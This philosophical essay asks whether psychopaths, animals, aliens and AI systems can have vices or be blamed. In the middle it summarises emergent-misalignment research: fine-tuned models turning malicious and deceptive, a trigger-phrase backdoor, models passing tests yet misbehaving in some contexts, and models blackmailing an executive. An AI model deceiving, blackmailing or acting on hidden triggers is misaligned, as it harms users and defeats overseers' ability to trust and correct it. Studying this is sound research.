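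Levy replies that responsibility requires control, and control requires knowing what one is doing. He accepts that an attitude like the officer's is bad, but distinguishes being a bad person from being a blameworthy one. Phineas Gage, a railway foreman, became unreliable and antisocial after an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull. Levy thinks Gage was plausibly a disagreeable person after the accident, but not therefore to blame for being one.

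Levy also objects to the argument that people are responsible for their attitudes because attitudes are the kind of thing that responds to judgement. Suppose almost every other intelligent species in the galaxy could change its height by changing its judgements. Height would then be that kind of thing too, yet humans would still not be responsible for theirs. Levy grants that it makes sense to ask racists to justify their views, but this may be because the request draws their attention to the flaw and so helps them gain control over it. That would not show that they were already responsible for it.

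Levy's distinction seems right, and it means that a being can have a vice without being to blame for it. But if a bad trait need not be under anyone's control, something other than lack of control must explain why the surgeon's tremor is not a vice. Adams's criterion explains this well, even for those who reject his view of blame. The tremor is not a state of mind, and the warehouse program's data about positions and speeds are too poor for it to appreciate what an injury is.

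The aliens know that humans feel pain, so their indifference looks much more like a vice. But knowing about pain may not be enough if they cannot see it as a reason to act differently, which is also the main doubt about calling psychopaths cruel. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing about injury, grief and betrayal, so it does not lack data about suffering. It is unclear, though, whether it has attitudes towards people or only produces text like that of someone who does.

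### From insecure code to general malice

Researchers can study how bad dispositions arise in language models by creating them on purpose. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, continuing its training on a small, specialised set of 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. When they then asked the model about other subjects, some of its answers told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for wiping out humanity. *Nature* published a later version of the study in January 2026.

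The frequency of such answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked because they elicited interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for the code in order to teach a computer security class. This model did not become broadly malign. If the original effect were just a habit of writing bad code that had spread, the harmless purpose should have made little difference. The original model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would sabotage an unsuspecting user, which is closer to an attitude than to an involuntary defect such as a tremor.

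Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found the effect again. They also trained twelve open models, whose weights anyone can download, on secure and insecure code. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences to complete, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described tracking the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life.

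Only two of the twelve models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became reliably worse in both training runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. On average, the affected models had acquired 93% of the coding skill before their other answers deteriorated, so stopping training early usually prevented the deterioration. But when Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve models on reckless medical advice, all twelve became more malign on the same test, perhaps because such advice already involves disregard for people's safety. That makes the result less surprising and weaker evidence that narrow training had affected unrelated behaviour.

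Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of thirteen datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, with 3,202 test items. To rule out behaviour that a dataset had taught directly, they left out test items on that dataset's subject. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed. Their score is the increase in bad behaviour divided by the largest possible increase, so 0 means no change and 1 means the model now always misbehaves.

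| Model | Average over all behaviours | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The two newest models changed least, but this is not clear evidence that newer models resist corruption. The training method adjusted only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, which may explain why it did not change, and Gemma-4-31B still became considerably more deceptive. Ministral-3-14B changed most, but it also lost some general ability, so some of its worse answers may come from incompetence. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model has only 70 billion parameters, so this does not contradict Schreiber and Goldstein.

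### Directions inside a model

Many kinds of bad answer are more likely to express one disposition than to be separate errors if they have a common cause inside a model. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), a study from Anthropic's research programme, Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for such causes. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers told a model to be evil, then to be good, and compared its average activations while it answered the same questions. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of possible activations, which they called a persona vector. They did the same for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for the tendency to make up facts.

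When the researchers pushed the model's activations in the "evil" direction, the model gave malicious answers without being told to. Training on flawed data moved the activations in the same direction, and the further they moved, the more of the trait the model showed. Pushing the activations the other way after training reduced the trait. Pushing them towards evil during training also made the model less likely to acquire it, probably because the push already produced the shift that the bad examples would otherwise have caused, so training changed the model itself less.

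These experiments, on two fairly small open models, show that the dispositions have a cause that researchers can locate and alter. That alone does not make the dispositions vices, since a chemist can also locate and alter what makes arsenic poisonous. But if one internal change produces malice towards many people on many subjects, that is roughly what we would expect from a model that had acquired something that works like an attitude. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, finds only limited evidence so far that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature.

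### How stable is the disposition?

*An Emergent Mirage* also describes how easily researchers can misjudge how permanent a disposition is. Models that had become malign seemed to recover after seeing only a few good examples, but the recovery depended largely on differences in answer length in the training data. Once the researchers removed those differences, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour repeatedly. Such a disposition is probably not a vice in Aristotle's sense, because he thought a vice was a settled state of character.

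The disposition is also uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a question before the narrow training help to predict how badly it will answer that question afterwards. So where the malice appears depends partly on how the model already represented the question. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of trained models that had identical scores on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Deception showed the largest difference in 63% of those cases, and discrimination in 21%. Calling both models in a pair "malign" can therefore hide that training made one considerably more deceptive.

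However, human character may be less consistent than people suppose. In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry. Situationists like Gilbert Harman and John Doris conclude from findings like this that few people have broad traits such as compassion. Doris allows that people may have narrower ones, such as being compassionate when not in a hurry.

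A defender of character can reply that we learn little about anyone from one afternoon, and that a person's behaviour may be quite consistent once we know how they see each situation. Whoever is right, it would be unfair to require more consistency of a machine than humans show. A man who is charming to his friends and cruel to waiters has a vice, even though it depends on his company. Betley and colleagues found a similar dependence on context in a model they trained to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. The model was malign on other subjects when the phrase was present and behaved normally otherwise. Domingues and colleagues also cite research in which models passed standard tests after attempted cures but misbehaved in certain contexts.

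It matters little that engineers can remove such dispositions by retraining. In a related case, Levy imagines a neuroscientist who changes a man's character for the worse and may later change it back. He thinks it absurd that the man's blameworthiness now should depend on what she does later. It would be just as odd if the man's cruelty counted as a trait only once she could no longer reverse it. A disposition is lasting if it persists when nobody interferes, and by that standard a language model with fixed weights may keep its dispositions better than most people do.

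### The model or the character it plays?

Many of the models in these experiments may only be playing a villain. This reading is natural for persona vectors, because the method finds the "evil" direction by telling a model to be evil. One common explanation of emergent misalignment is that a model can play many characters, and training on bad examples makes a malicious one more likely to appear. One might think that the character's malice is no more the model's than Iago's is Shakespeare's.

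But Shakespeare had his own views and could stop writing. Nobody asked the retrained models to play a villain, and the unfinished sentences did not suggest one. If an actor became vindictive whenever he had no part to play, his friends would eventually stop treating it as acting. A model may have no attitudes of its own that differ from those of the character it usually plays. In that case, we can reasonably attribute the character's dispositions to the model, at least while training keeps that character as the default.

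This still differs from human vice in an important way, because a one-sentence instruction can replace one character with another, and the same network may then produce kindness just as skilfully. A cruel man cannot usually become kind because someone has described a kind man to him. The disposition to play a malicious character by default seems to belong to the model, but it is shallower than the character's malice would be in a person. Whether it is a vice depends on whether the malicious character's aims really function as the model's attitudes, and current evidence does not settle this.

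### Spite

Spite is a useful test of these accounts because it has a simple mathematical definition. Suppose an agent values an outcome at

U = own payoff + w × other's payoff

The weight w measures how much the other party's payoff matters to the agent. It is positive for a benevolent agent, zero for an indifferent one, and negative for a spiteful one. A spiteful agent will give up some of its own payoff to reduce the other party's, if the reduction is large enough relative to its own loss.

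Suppose the financier and her rival each earn 10 if they leave each other alone. Either can sabotage the other, which lowers the saboteur's earnings by 2 and the victim's by 6. A purely selfish person would never do it. If the financier's weight is −0.5, she values the outcomes as follows.

| What happens | Her payoff | His payoff | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sabotages | 10 | 10 | 5 |
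| Only she sabotages | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Only he sabotages | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Both sabotage | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Whatever he does, she prefers to sabotage him, because she loses 2 but gains 0.5 × 6 = 3 from his loss. The same is true of anyone whose weight is below −1/3. If he is equally spiteful, they sabotage each other and end up with 2 each. Each values that outcome at 1, compared with 5 if neither had sabotaged the other, so spite leaves them both worse off even by their own spiteful standards.

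An agent's behaviour does not always reveal what weight it gives to others' welfare. In a game such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a spiteful player and a selfish one rank all outcomes the same way. We can tell them apart only by choices in which the agent must give something up to hurt someone.

A negative weight is a harmful disposition, but it isn't necessarily a vice. Suppose a company rewards a bidding program for the company's profit minus a competitor's profit. If the program learns to pursue exactly that reward, its weight is −1, which makes it twice as spiteful as the financier by this measure. But the program may have no representation of the people who depend on the competitor's profits. A judge who is willing to give up something to see a fraudster lose his gains also has a negative weight, and she may simply want justice.

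Adams's account of bad desires helps to explain the difference. He thinks it is generally blameworthy to want something bad for its own sake, such as another person's suffering, but not to want something that is bad only because of the circumstances. Wanting to go to the beach on a working day is inconvenient but not wicked. A man who becomes an executioner because he wants to inflict violence has a wicked desire, even if capital punishment is right. The financier wants her rival to suffer, whereas the bidding program is trying to lower a number, which is not bad in itself.

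A negative weight is not necessary for vice either. The aliens give human welfare zero weight, so they are not spiteful, but burning an inhabited valley for convenience may still show a vice. Vice depends on what the weight attaches to and whether the agent understands it. To test this, one could show the program and the financier forged accounts in which the competitor has lost everything. The accounts would fully satisfy the program's objective. The financier, who can read her competitor's feelings almost without error, would see that he was perfectly happy and would keep trying to harm him.

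## Can a being that cannot grasp moral reasons be blamed?

The aliens who burn the inhabited valley do not see human pain as a reason to land somewhere else, so they seem to lack moral competence, at least where humans are concerned. Philosophers disagree about whether a being without moral competence can be blamed for the harm it does, and their usual example is the human psychopath.

The psychopath in these arguments is simpler than any real patient. By assumption, he is generally rational, so he can plan, deliberate and act on his conclusions, but he cannot see another person's pain as a reason not to cause it. The example used here is the man who swindles the widow out of her savings.

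### Three views of the psychopath

Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, describes three views of a psychopath who cannot grasp moral reasons. Dana Nelkin holds that he is neither cruel nor to blame. Gary Watson holds that he is cruel but not accountable. T. M. Scanlon, Smith and Talbert himself hold that he is cruel and that his cruelty is enough to make him accountable.

Nelkin concedes that psychopaths who deliberately hurt people look like the clearest examples of evil. But she thinks that cruelty involves a kind of moral disregard, and that people cannot show this disregard for considerations they cannot grasp. On her view, the swindler does the widow great harm without being cruel to her.

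Watson thinks the swindler's conduct does show what he is like. The man reflects on what he wants and endorses it, which makes him cruel and not merely dangerous. But holding someone accountable means making a moral demand of him, and Watson thinks such demands make sense only between beings who can recognise one another's claims. The widow can rightly judge the swindler cruel, but if she resents him, she is in effect addressing a complaint to someone who cannot understand it as one.

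Defenders of the unified view reply that the swindler has something to justify, because he has judged that his victim's savings are worth taking and that her distress is no reason not to take them. Smith requires only that a demand for justification make sense in principle, even if nobody is in a position to make it. She also notes that Scanlon has moved away from tying moral criticism to such demands and now puts more weight on what people's attitudes mean for their relations with others. This makes it easier to blame a psychopath, who can damage his relations with other people whether or not he could justify his conduct to them.

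The dispute is about blame, not public safety. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, reaches the same conclusion as Watson, but he doesn't want psychopaths released. He thinks courts should find them not guilty by reason of insanity and confine them in secure institutions that focus on treatment and management. Similarly, people could defend the valley against the aliens, or switch off a dangerous machine, without first deciding whether either was to blame.

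### Psychlops

Talbert argues that the psychopath can be blamed because he can judge that the widow's pain is no reason to stop, and acting on this judgement expresses contempt for her. Talbert thinks this is so even though the psychopath has no idea of moral standing, and so cannot judge that the widow's standing is too weak a reason to stop.

Watson tests this argument with an imaginary creature called Psychlops. The only practical judgements it can make are that something's flavour is a reason to eat it and that anything leading to a tasty meal is worth doing. If Psychlops eats a man, its behaviour implies that his death does not matter. Yet Watson calls it "too simple a creature to be malicious, as distinct from ferocious", which seems right. The man's death could never have struck Psychlops as relevant, so it has not considered his death and dismissed it. The warehouse program, which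 has no view about injuries, is in much the same position.

Nelkin concludes that psychopaths may be no more capable of ill will than Psychlops, since neither can see other people's interests as reasons. Watson does not draw this conclusion. Psychopaths live among other people as colleagues, relatives and rivals. They can oppose an aim just because a particular person holds it, and some of them enjoy causing pain. Talbert adds that a psychopath weighs many kinds of reasons, as other people do, whereas Psychlops weighs only one.

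Watson and Talbert have the stronger argument. Psychlops cannot grasp moral reasons, but it also has no idea of its victim as someone with hopes and plans. The swindler cannot grasp moral reasons either, but to deceive the widow he has to work out what she wants, whom she trusts and what would make her suspicious. The Psychlops example therefore shows that malice requires some understanding of the victim, but not that it requires an understanding of morality.

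### The psychopath who likes to please people

Nelkin's further argument starts from kindness. She imagines a psychopath who enjoys beer, cigarettes, car chases and seeing other people have a good time, especially when he is the cause of their pleasure. But he does not regard their interests as reasons to act, and would no more act for their sake than for the sake of the cars.

Nelkin thinks that this man is not kind, because being kind means doing something for another person's sake. She argues by symmetry that if a taste for causing pleasure is not kindness, a taste for causing pain is not cruelty. She isn't sure what cruelty requires in place of acting for someone's sake. But she thinks it requires some further judgement, for instance that the victim's moral standing is not a good enough reason to stop, and that a psychopath cannot make that judgement.

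Talbert accepts the symmetry for the sake of argument and questions the claim about kindness. He suspects that the man's seedy tastes influence our reaction. If the man instead loved poetry and opera, and the pleasures he gave people really improved their lives, he still would not be acting out of love, but he would be drawn to something that is in fact good. Kant thought that people who spread joy because they enjoy doing so are amiable, though he denied that their actions have moral worth. And someone who thanks a stranger for a favour doesn't take back her thanks when she learns that he enjoyed doing it. Talbert concludes that something like gratitude is appropriate towards the pleasant psychopath, and something like resentment towards the nasty one.

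The symmetry between kindness and cruelty is also doubtful. A kind person goes on helping when it stops being fun, so someone who helps only for fun falls short of kindness. But a person can stop hurting others when it bores him and still be cruel, since hurting someone for fun is one of the clearest examples of cruelty. Nelkin could reply that we are thinking of sadists who understand what they owe their victims, and that they are cruel because of this understanding. She may be right, but she needs an argument for this that does not depend on the comparison with kindness.

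Talbert's conclusion also depends on what resentment is. Many philosophers think that an emotion represents its object in a certain way, as fear represents something as dangerous, and is fitting if the representation is accurate. Resentment may represent its target as someone who could have recognised the moral reasons against what he did, in which case the widow's resentment misrepresents the swindler. Or it may represent him only as having treated her, intentionally and without justification, in a way she did not deserve, which is true of him. Talbert finds this simpler account plausible. Even if it is wrong, he thinks a closely related emotion that feels much the same fits the psychopath.

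This fallback brings Talbert close to Watson. Watson objects to responses that involve making a demand of someone who cannot understand it, but he need not object to an angry emotion that involves no demand. The two would then disagree mainly about which emotion to call resentment. Both would still disagree with Nelkin, who denies that the swindler has shown the widow any ill will.

### Unused moral understanding

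Nelkin distinguishes between being unable to see that someone's suffering is bad and seeing that it is bad but not caring. She calls only the second indifference, and thinks that only indifference is a vice. Talbert argues that this distinction excuses too many people.

He asks us to imagine two people who each injure someone because it will help them get what they want. Both foresee the injury, and neither thinks much about whether it is justified. One is a psychopath, and the other is an ordinary person who might have realised that she was doing wrong if she had thought about it. Her ability to understand moral reasons played no part in what she did, so she did not knowingly reject them any more than the psychopath did. If only a knowing rejection counts as ill will, then blame requires actual moral understanding and not just the capacity for it. Many thoughtless people who seem to be to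 blame would then be innocent.

Gideon Rosen holds that a wrongdoer is to blame only if she acts against her own better judgement, or if her moral ignorance results from her having done so earlier. William FitzPatrick holds that she is also to blame if it was reasonable to expect her to avoid or correct her ignorance.

FitzPatrick's proposal suggests a reply for Nelkin. The ordinary attacker's unused ability may not change what her act expressed, but it makes it fair to expect better of her. She could have stopped to think, and that might have helped, whereas the psychopath would not have found a moral reason to stop after any amount of thinking. This is a good argument for holding the two accountable in different ways, since accountability is partly a matter of fairness. But it doesn't show that the psychopath isn't cruel, because someone can be cruel even if it was never fair to expect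 better of them. So the reply defends Watson's view better than Nelkin's.

Talbert raises a related doubt in *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). He argues that Shoemaker has less reason than he supposes to require certain abilities for his three senses of responsibility, so the three may not be separate forms of responsibility. In *Responses to Watson, Talbert, and McKenna* (2018), Shoemaker reconsiders what talk of capacities adds to his theory, but he and Talbert have not settled the matter.

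### What real psychopaths understand

The evidence about real psychopaths is disputed. Children as young as three can tell that hitting would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine. In the 1990s, the psychologist James Blair found that imprisoned psychopaths did not reliably draw this distinction. Surprisingly, they treated too many rules as binding regardless of what an authority said. Blair suspected that they were trying to appear reformed in the hope of early release.

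Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) removed this incentive by telling participants that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules. Psychopaths then did as well as other people. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that this changed the task to predicting which acts most people would call wrong. An anthropologist can do that for a community whose morality she rejects. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers, as one would expect if psychopaths had worked out how other people use moral words.

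Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators also tested prisoners with a task in which a word such as "murder" should trigger a negative reaction in less than a second, too fast for conscious control. Prisoners low in psychopathy had this reaction, but in those high in psychopathy it was much weaker or absent, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. He concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them. This conclusion may be too strong, because the lack of an automatic reaction is not conclusive evidence that someone lacks understanding. He compares the method to tests for implicit racial bias, and someone who shows such a bias may still sincerely believe in racial equality.

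Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, argues that how good an excuse psychopaths have depends on what exactly they are missing. If the swindler merely fails to share the widow's distress, he may know exactly why people condemn fraud and be unmoved. Finlay thinks this would be too easy an excuse. If the swindler doesn't understand her distress, he may be unaware of the reason against hurting her, which is a much better excuse. Finlay thinks the evidence favours a deficit in understanding. Psychopaths do poorly on some tests of recognising emotions, and they often explain why an act is wrong by citing "the rules" rather than what it does to the victim. However, he also cites a research survey by Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong that found no conclusive evidence that psychopaths are bad at moral judgement.

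Finlay still thinks that psychopaths may be morally responsible for some of what they do. On the view he sketches, people are to blame for a wrong if they did it intentionally, knew the facts that made it wrong and had no false belief that would excuse them, even if they were unable to care. Blame in this sense is a negative judgement of someone's character, which Finlay thinks can be just even where punishment would be unjust. This is close to what Watson calls attributability, so Finlay and Watson may disagree less about psychopaths than their use of the word "responsible" suggests.

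### Harm that only a person can suffer

Levy argues that many psychopaths deserve less blame even if they know what morality requires. He holds that the blame an act deserves depends on its moral content, meaning what the agent intends and which facts the agent is aware of and treats as potentially relevant.

Persons can suffer a kind of harm that most animals cannot, because they have plans that extend over years. Killing a person ends these plans, and injuring her interferes with them. Levy argues that nobody can intend this kind of harm, or knowingly ignore it, without understanding what it is to have a life with such plans. He thinks many psychopaths do not understand this because they are poor at mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future from the inside. One prisoner said he planned to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he was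 not qualified for any of these jobs. Another said the man he had murdered had "learned a hard lesson about life". A third felt no worse about the people he had hurt than about squashing a bug.

So on Levy's view, a psychopath may intend to harm someone, but he cannot intend to harm her as a person. His act is at most comparable to what other people do when they harm an animal. Levy concludes that psychopaths usually deserve much less blame than other offenders, and that some may deserve none.

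Levy acknowledges that some manipulative psychopaths pursue long-term plans successfully and so seem to have fewer problems with mental time travel. The swindler is probably one of them, since carrying out a long fraud requires a good idea of the victim's future as well as one's own. The argument applies better to impulsive psychopaths, who Levy says are also more likely to commit murder and assault.

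The comparison with animals still allows a good deal of blame even for them, since most people strongly condemn someone who tortures a dog. The link between mental time travel and understanding persons is also uncertain, since a woman who had lost all memory of her own past might still know that murder ends someone's plans.

Levy also argues that someone who has only learned moral rules from outside expresses very little by breaking them. Suppose a psychopath lives in a slave-owning society and ignores a rule that requires him to help catch an escaped slave. His neighbours consider this wrong, but his act involves no attitude to any genuine moral reason. To him, breaking a genuine moral rule is no different. Levy thinks if he is excused in the first case, he should also be largely excused in the second.

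But the swindler knows that the widow will suffer when he breaks the rule against fraud, and he goes ahead anyway. Whatever he thinks of the rule, his act includes the judgement that her suffering is no reason to stop. Ignoring the search for the slave, by contrast, includes no such judgement about anyone. Levy can say that the swindler fails to see her suffering as a moral reason, but we would still have to ask whether blame requires him to see it that way.

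### Animals with some moral sensitivity

Psychopaths can reason but have little or no sensitivity to other people's suffering, while some animals may have that sensitivity without much ability to reason. In Chile, for example, a dog weaved through highway traffic to drag an unconscious dog to safety. An elephant called Grace tried to help the dying matriarch of another family and was distressed when she failed.

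The philosopher Mark Rowlands calls such animals moral subjects. He thinks they can act for moral reasons but are not responsible for what they do. On his account, Grace's distress at the matriarch's condition is a moral emotion because it is appropriate only if that condition really is bad. Grace need not be able to think that it is bad. Moral agents, by contrast, understand what they are doing and can evaluate it, which Rowlands thinks animals can do only to a very small extent.

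In *Letting Animals Off the Hook* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024), Nicolas Delon argues that this middle category is hard to maintain. On one prominent theory, people are responsible for acts that express their quality of will, meaning their goodwill, ill will or indifference. They can deserve praise without knowing that they are acting well. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, and the philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks he deserves praise because he responds to the fact that Jim is a person. Arpaly does not think that animals can respond to moral reasons. But if Rowlands is right that they can, and Arpaly is right about Huckleberry, it is hard to see why Grace does not deserve some praise too. Delon concludes that animals must be either more responsible or less moral than Rowlands says.

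If animals are more responsible, some of them may also deserve blame. Orcas, for example, torment baby seals, and chimpanzees sometimes kill infant chimpanzees. Delon worries that people would treat wolves and coyotes even worse if they came to think of them as wicked. That risk is a good reason to be careful about what we say, but it isn't evidence about what the animals are like.

Other philosophers suggest that animals are accountable only to one another. Dorna Behdadi argues that dogs and their relatives follow shared norms when they play, and respond to violations in ways that resemble asking for and giving explanations. A dog could then be accountable to other dogs but not to its owner, who does not share those norms.

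Delon is inclined to separate appraising an animal's character from holding it accountable. We can admire a dog for its bravery without supposing that it must answer to us when it is cowardly. Watson takes a similar view of psychopaths but does not extend it to animals, because he thinks that only a being that can adopt ends of its own is open to this kind of appraisal. Delon points out that Watson's view oddly allows us to assess the characters of psychopaths, who do not respond to moral reasons, but not those of animals that perhaps do.

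Grace's case also bears on Nelkin's argument about kindness. If Grace was moved by the matriarch's distress and wanted to relieve it, she came closer to acting for another's sake than the psychopath who enjoys pleasing people. Kindness may therefore require concern for others but not moral understanding. If so, the symmetry between kindness and cruelty does not support the claim that cruelty requires moral understanding. Nothing suggests that the cat that plays with a mouse is sensitive to the mouse's distress, so it has neither Grace's concern nor the swindler's grasp of what his victim is going through.

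### Indifferent aliens

The aliens who burn the valley are useful in the debate about psychopaths because they are competent in some respects. If they keep their promises to one another because they see one another's interests as reasons, they are more like a racist who cares only about his own group than like a psychopath.

On Nelkin's view, whether the aliens are to blame therefore depends on whether they could come to see human pain as a reason. They may be to blame if they could but never bothered to think about it. If their nature makes it impossible, burning the valley was neither cruel nor blameworthy, however many people died. This is hard to accept, but less so than it first seems, because Nelkin can still say that the deaths were terrible and that humans had every right to resist.

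Watson's view implies that the aliens are callous whether or not they could have learned better, since they knew what the fire would do and chose it after reflection. Whether they are accountable depends on whether they and humans could recognise each other's claims. Beings that make promises already know what it is to owe something to someone, so they may be able to extend this to humans. If they cannot, resenting them is pointless, as Watson thinks it is with psychopaths. Shoemaker would probably ask a similar question, because he thinks accountability requires being able to take up another's point of view.

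On the unified view, the aliens are accountable even though they cannot grasp moral reasons. They judged that human deaths were no reason to land elsewhere, and survivors can resent them for that. The survivors can accuse them of indifference but not of malice, because the aliens did not want anyone to die.

Levy's argument about persons does little to excuse the aliens, because they have plans of their own and so know what it is to have a life that someone can ruin. The argument would reduce their blame only if they failed to realise that humans have such lives, which might happen if human plans seemed as brief and simple to them as an insect's plans seem to us.

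### An agent that recites moral rules

Suppose engineers give the warehouse program a language model and a detailed model of the workers. It can now explain that risking someone's leg to save a few seconds is wrong, and describe what losing the use of a leg would mean for the man in the aisle. It still sends the forklift down the aisle at full speed, because none of this affects its choice of route.

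On Nelkin's view, the program's blameworthiness depends on whether it grasps what it recites. If it only produces the right words, it is no more to blame than Psychlops, but if it grasps them, it sees the moral reason and does not act on it, which she calls indifference. The models that blackmailed an executive after writing that blackmail was unethical could fall into either category. A high score on a test of moral knowledge would not settle which. Levy's objection to the experiment with psychopaths applies more strongly here, because developers first train language models to predict what people write, which includes predicting what they would call wrong.

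How the program handles unfamiliar cases would be better evidence. If it can identify the harm to the worker as what makes an act wrong, even when no familiar rule mentions that harm, it has at least some of the understanding that Finlay thinks many psychopaths lack. It would then be aware of the moral reasons but unmoved by them, and Finlay would not count being unmoved as an excuse.

Watson's verdict would depend on whether the program has ends that it can reflect on and endorse. If it has none, its knowledge of the workers makes it more dangerous than Psychlops but not malicious. The conduct of a program with such ends could show it to be callous, but it would still not be accountable if it could not recognise the worker's claim on it. It might apologise fluently when he complained, and even drive more slowly if instructed to, without recognising that he was entitled to complain. Watson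 thinks accountability depends on that recognition.

For Scanlon, Smith and Talbert, the choice of route matters much more than the recitation. The old program never considered the worker's injury, so it made no judgement about it. If the new one considers the injury and gives it no weight, its choice may express the sort of judgement for which Talbert blames the psychopath. The engineers may therefore have made the program blameworthy by giving it a better understanding of people, without making it any less concerned about people. Those who find this implausible may think the program lacks something besides moral competence, such as the capacity to feel anything.

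## Does a blameworthy agent have to be conscious?

The warehouse program that recites moral rules can describe what losing the use of a leg would mean for the worker, but nothing has ever hurt it. Many people would find it odd to resent such a machine. They may accept the consciousness requirement, the claim that only a being with phenomenal consciousness can be a moral agent. If the requirement is correct, a being without experiences is never to blame, whatever it does or knows.

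### Three arguments for the requirement

Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, holds that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles such as not harming innocent people, noticing when a principle applies, and applying it correctly in clear cases. These requirements don't explicitly include consciousness, so Himma's argument depends on a further premise, which his opponents deny, that nothing can deliberate or understand without being conscious.

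He also claims that praise and censure make sense only if their target can feel something like pride or shame. This seems right about one purpose of censure, but people also condemn tyrants who died centuries ago and can no longer feel ashamed. A defender of the claim can answer that the tyrants could feel shame when they were alive. Even so, the example suggests that someone can deserve censure without being able to be affected by it.

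In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It would give to charity, insult people and apologise, but feel no pleasure in saving a life and no guilt about killing someone. She concludes that neither zombies nor algorithms are moral agents, because they lack sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

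Véliz's argument has three premises. Moral agents act for moral reasons. An agent can act on the reason against hurting someone only if it understands what pain is. Only a being that has felt pain understands what pain is. The argument depends most on the third premise. Suppose a woman tells a zombie that it is standing on her foot and hurting her, and it steps back. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, because it has never felt pain. She does not require an agent to have felt the same pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. She also doesn't think that feeling pain is enough for moral agency. Psychopaths feel pain, but in her view they cannot appreciate morality because they lack remorse and sympathy.

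Some of her supporting points fit current systems poorly. She writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. That is truer of the spam filters and chess programs she mentions than of language models, which often change their answers when a user gives them a reason. She also warns that a machine told not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, because any such instruction is only a proxy for morality. This objection applies to moral agents built from rules, and developers do not build language models that way. So her case depends on whether a being that has never felt anything can understand suffering.

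Véliz also has a practical worry that if people start to blame machines, those who design and deploy them may escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful, but two parties can be to blame for the same injury, so blaming a machine need not excuse its makers.

Robert Sparrow gave a different argument in a 2007 discussion of military AI, which List quotes in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Sparrow argues that we cannot hold a machine responsible because we cannot punish it. He assumes that punishing a being means making it suffer, and that only a being we can punish can be responsible. Véliz agrees that locking a robot in a cell would only be a show of punishment, because the robot feels nothing and does not value its freedom.

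The premise that punishment requires suffering is open to doubt. A prisoner who comes to like his cell is still serving his sentence, so perhaps punishment only has to take something away from the offender. The argument depends more on the link between punishment and responsibility, which is also questionable. Nobody can punish a suicide bomber after his death, but he is still to blame. Sparrow's defenders can say that a responsible agent must be the kind of being that people could punish, as the bomber was until he died. This is a plausible condition for accountability, but not for attributability or answerability.

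### Moral capacities without experience

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines a team of philosophers and computer scientists who want to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any ability except experience, so it would not feel like anything to be the robot. She argues that the team could supply four capacities that moral agents need. She accepts that the robot needs access consciousness, which means that information in one part of its mind is available to other parts, such as memory and reasoning.

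Semler begins with action. She relies on a causal theory like Davidson's and argues that the beliefs, desires and intentions behind an act need not feel like anything. A woman who takes her passport to Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief does not feel like anything. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. Some theories tie desire to pleasure, but Semler replies that if getting what one wants causes pleasure, the pleasure cannot be the wanting itself.

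These examples show that a conscious person can have a belief or a desire without feeling it, but not that a being that never feels anything could have one. Someone might argue that a person's unfelt beliefs count as beliefs only because she can consciously bring them to mind. Semler can answer that the leading theories of belief contain no such condition, but anyone who rejects those theories will not accept even the first step of her argument.

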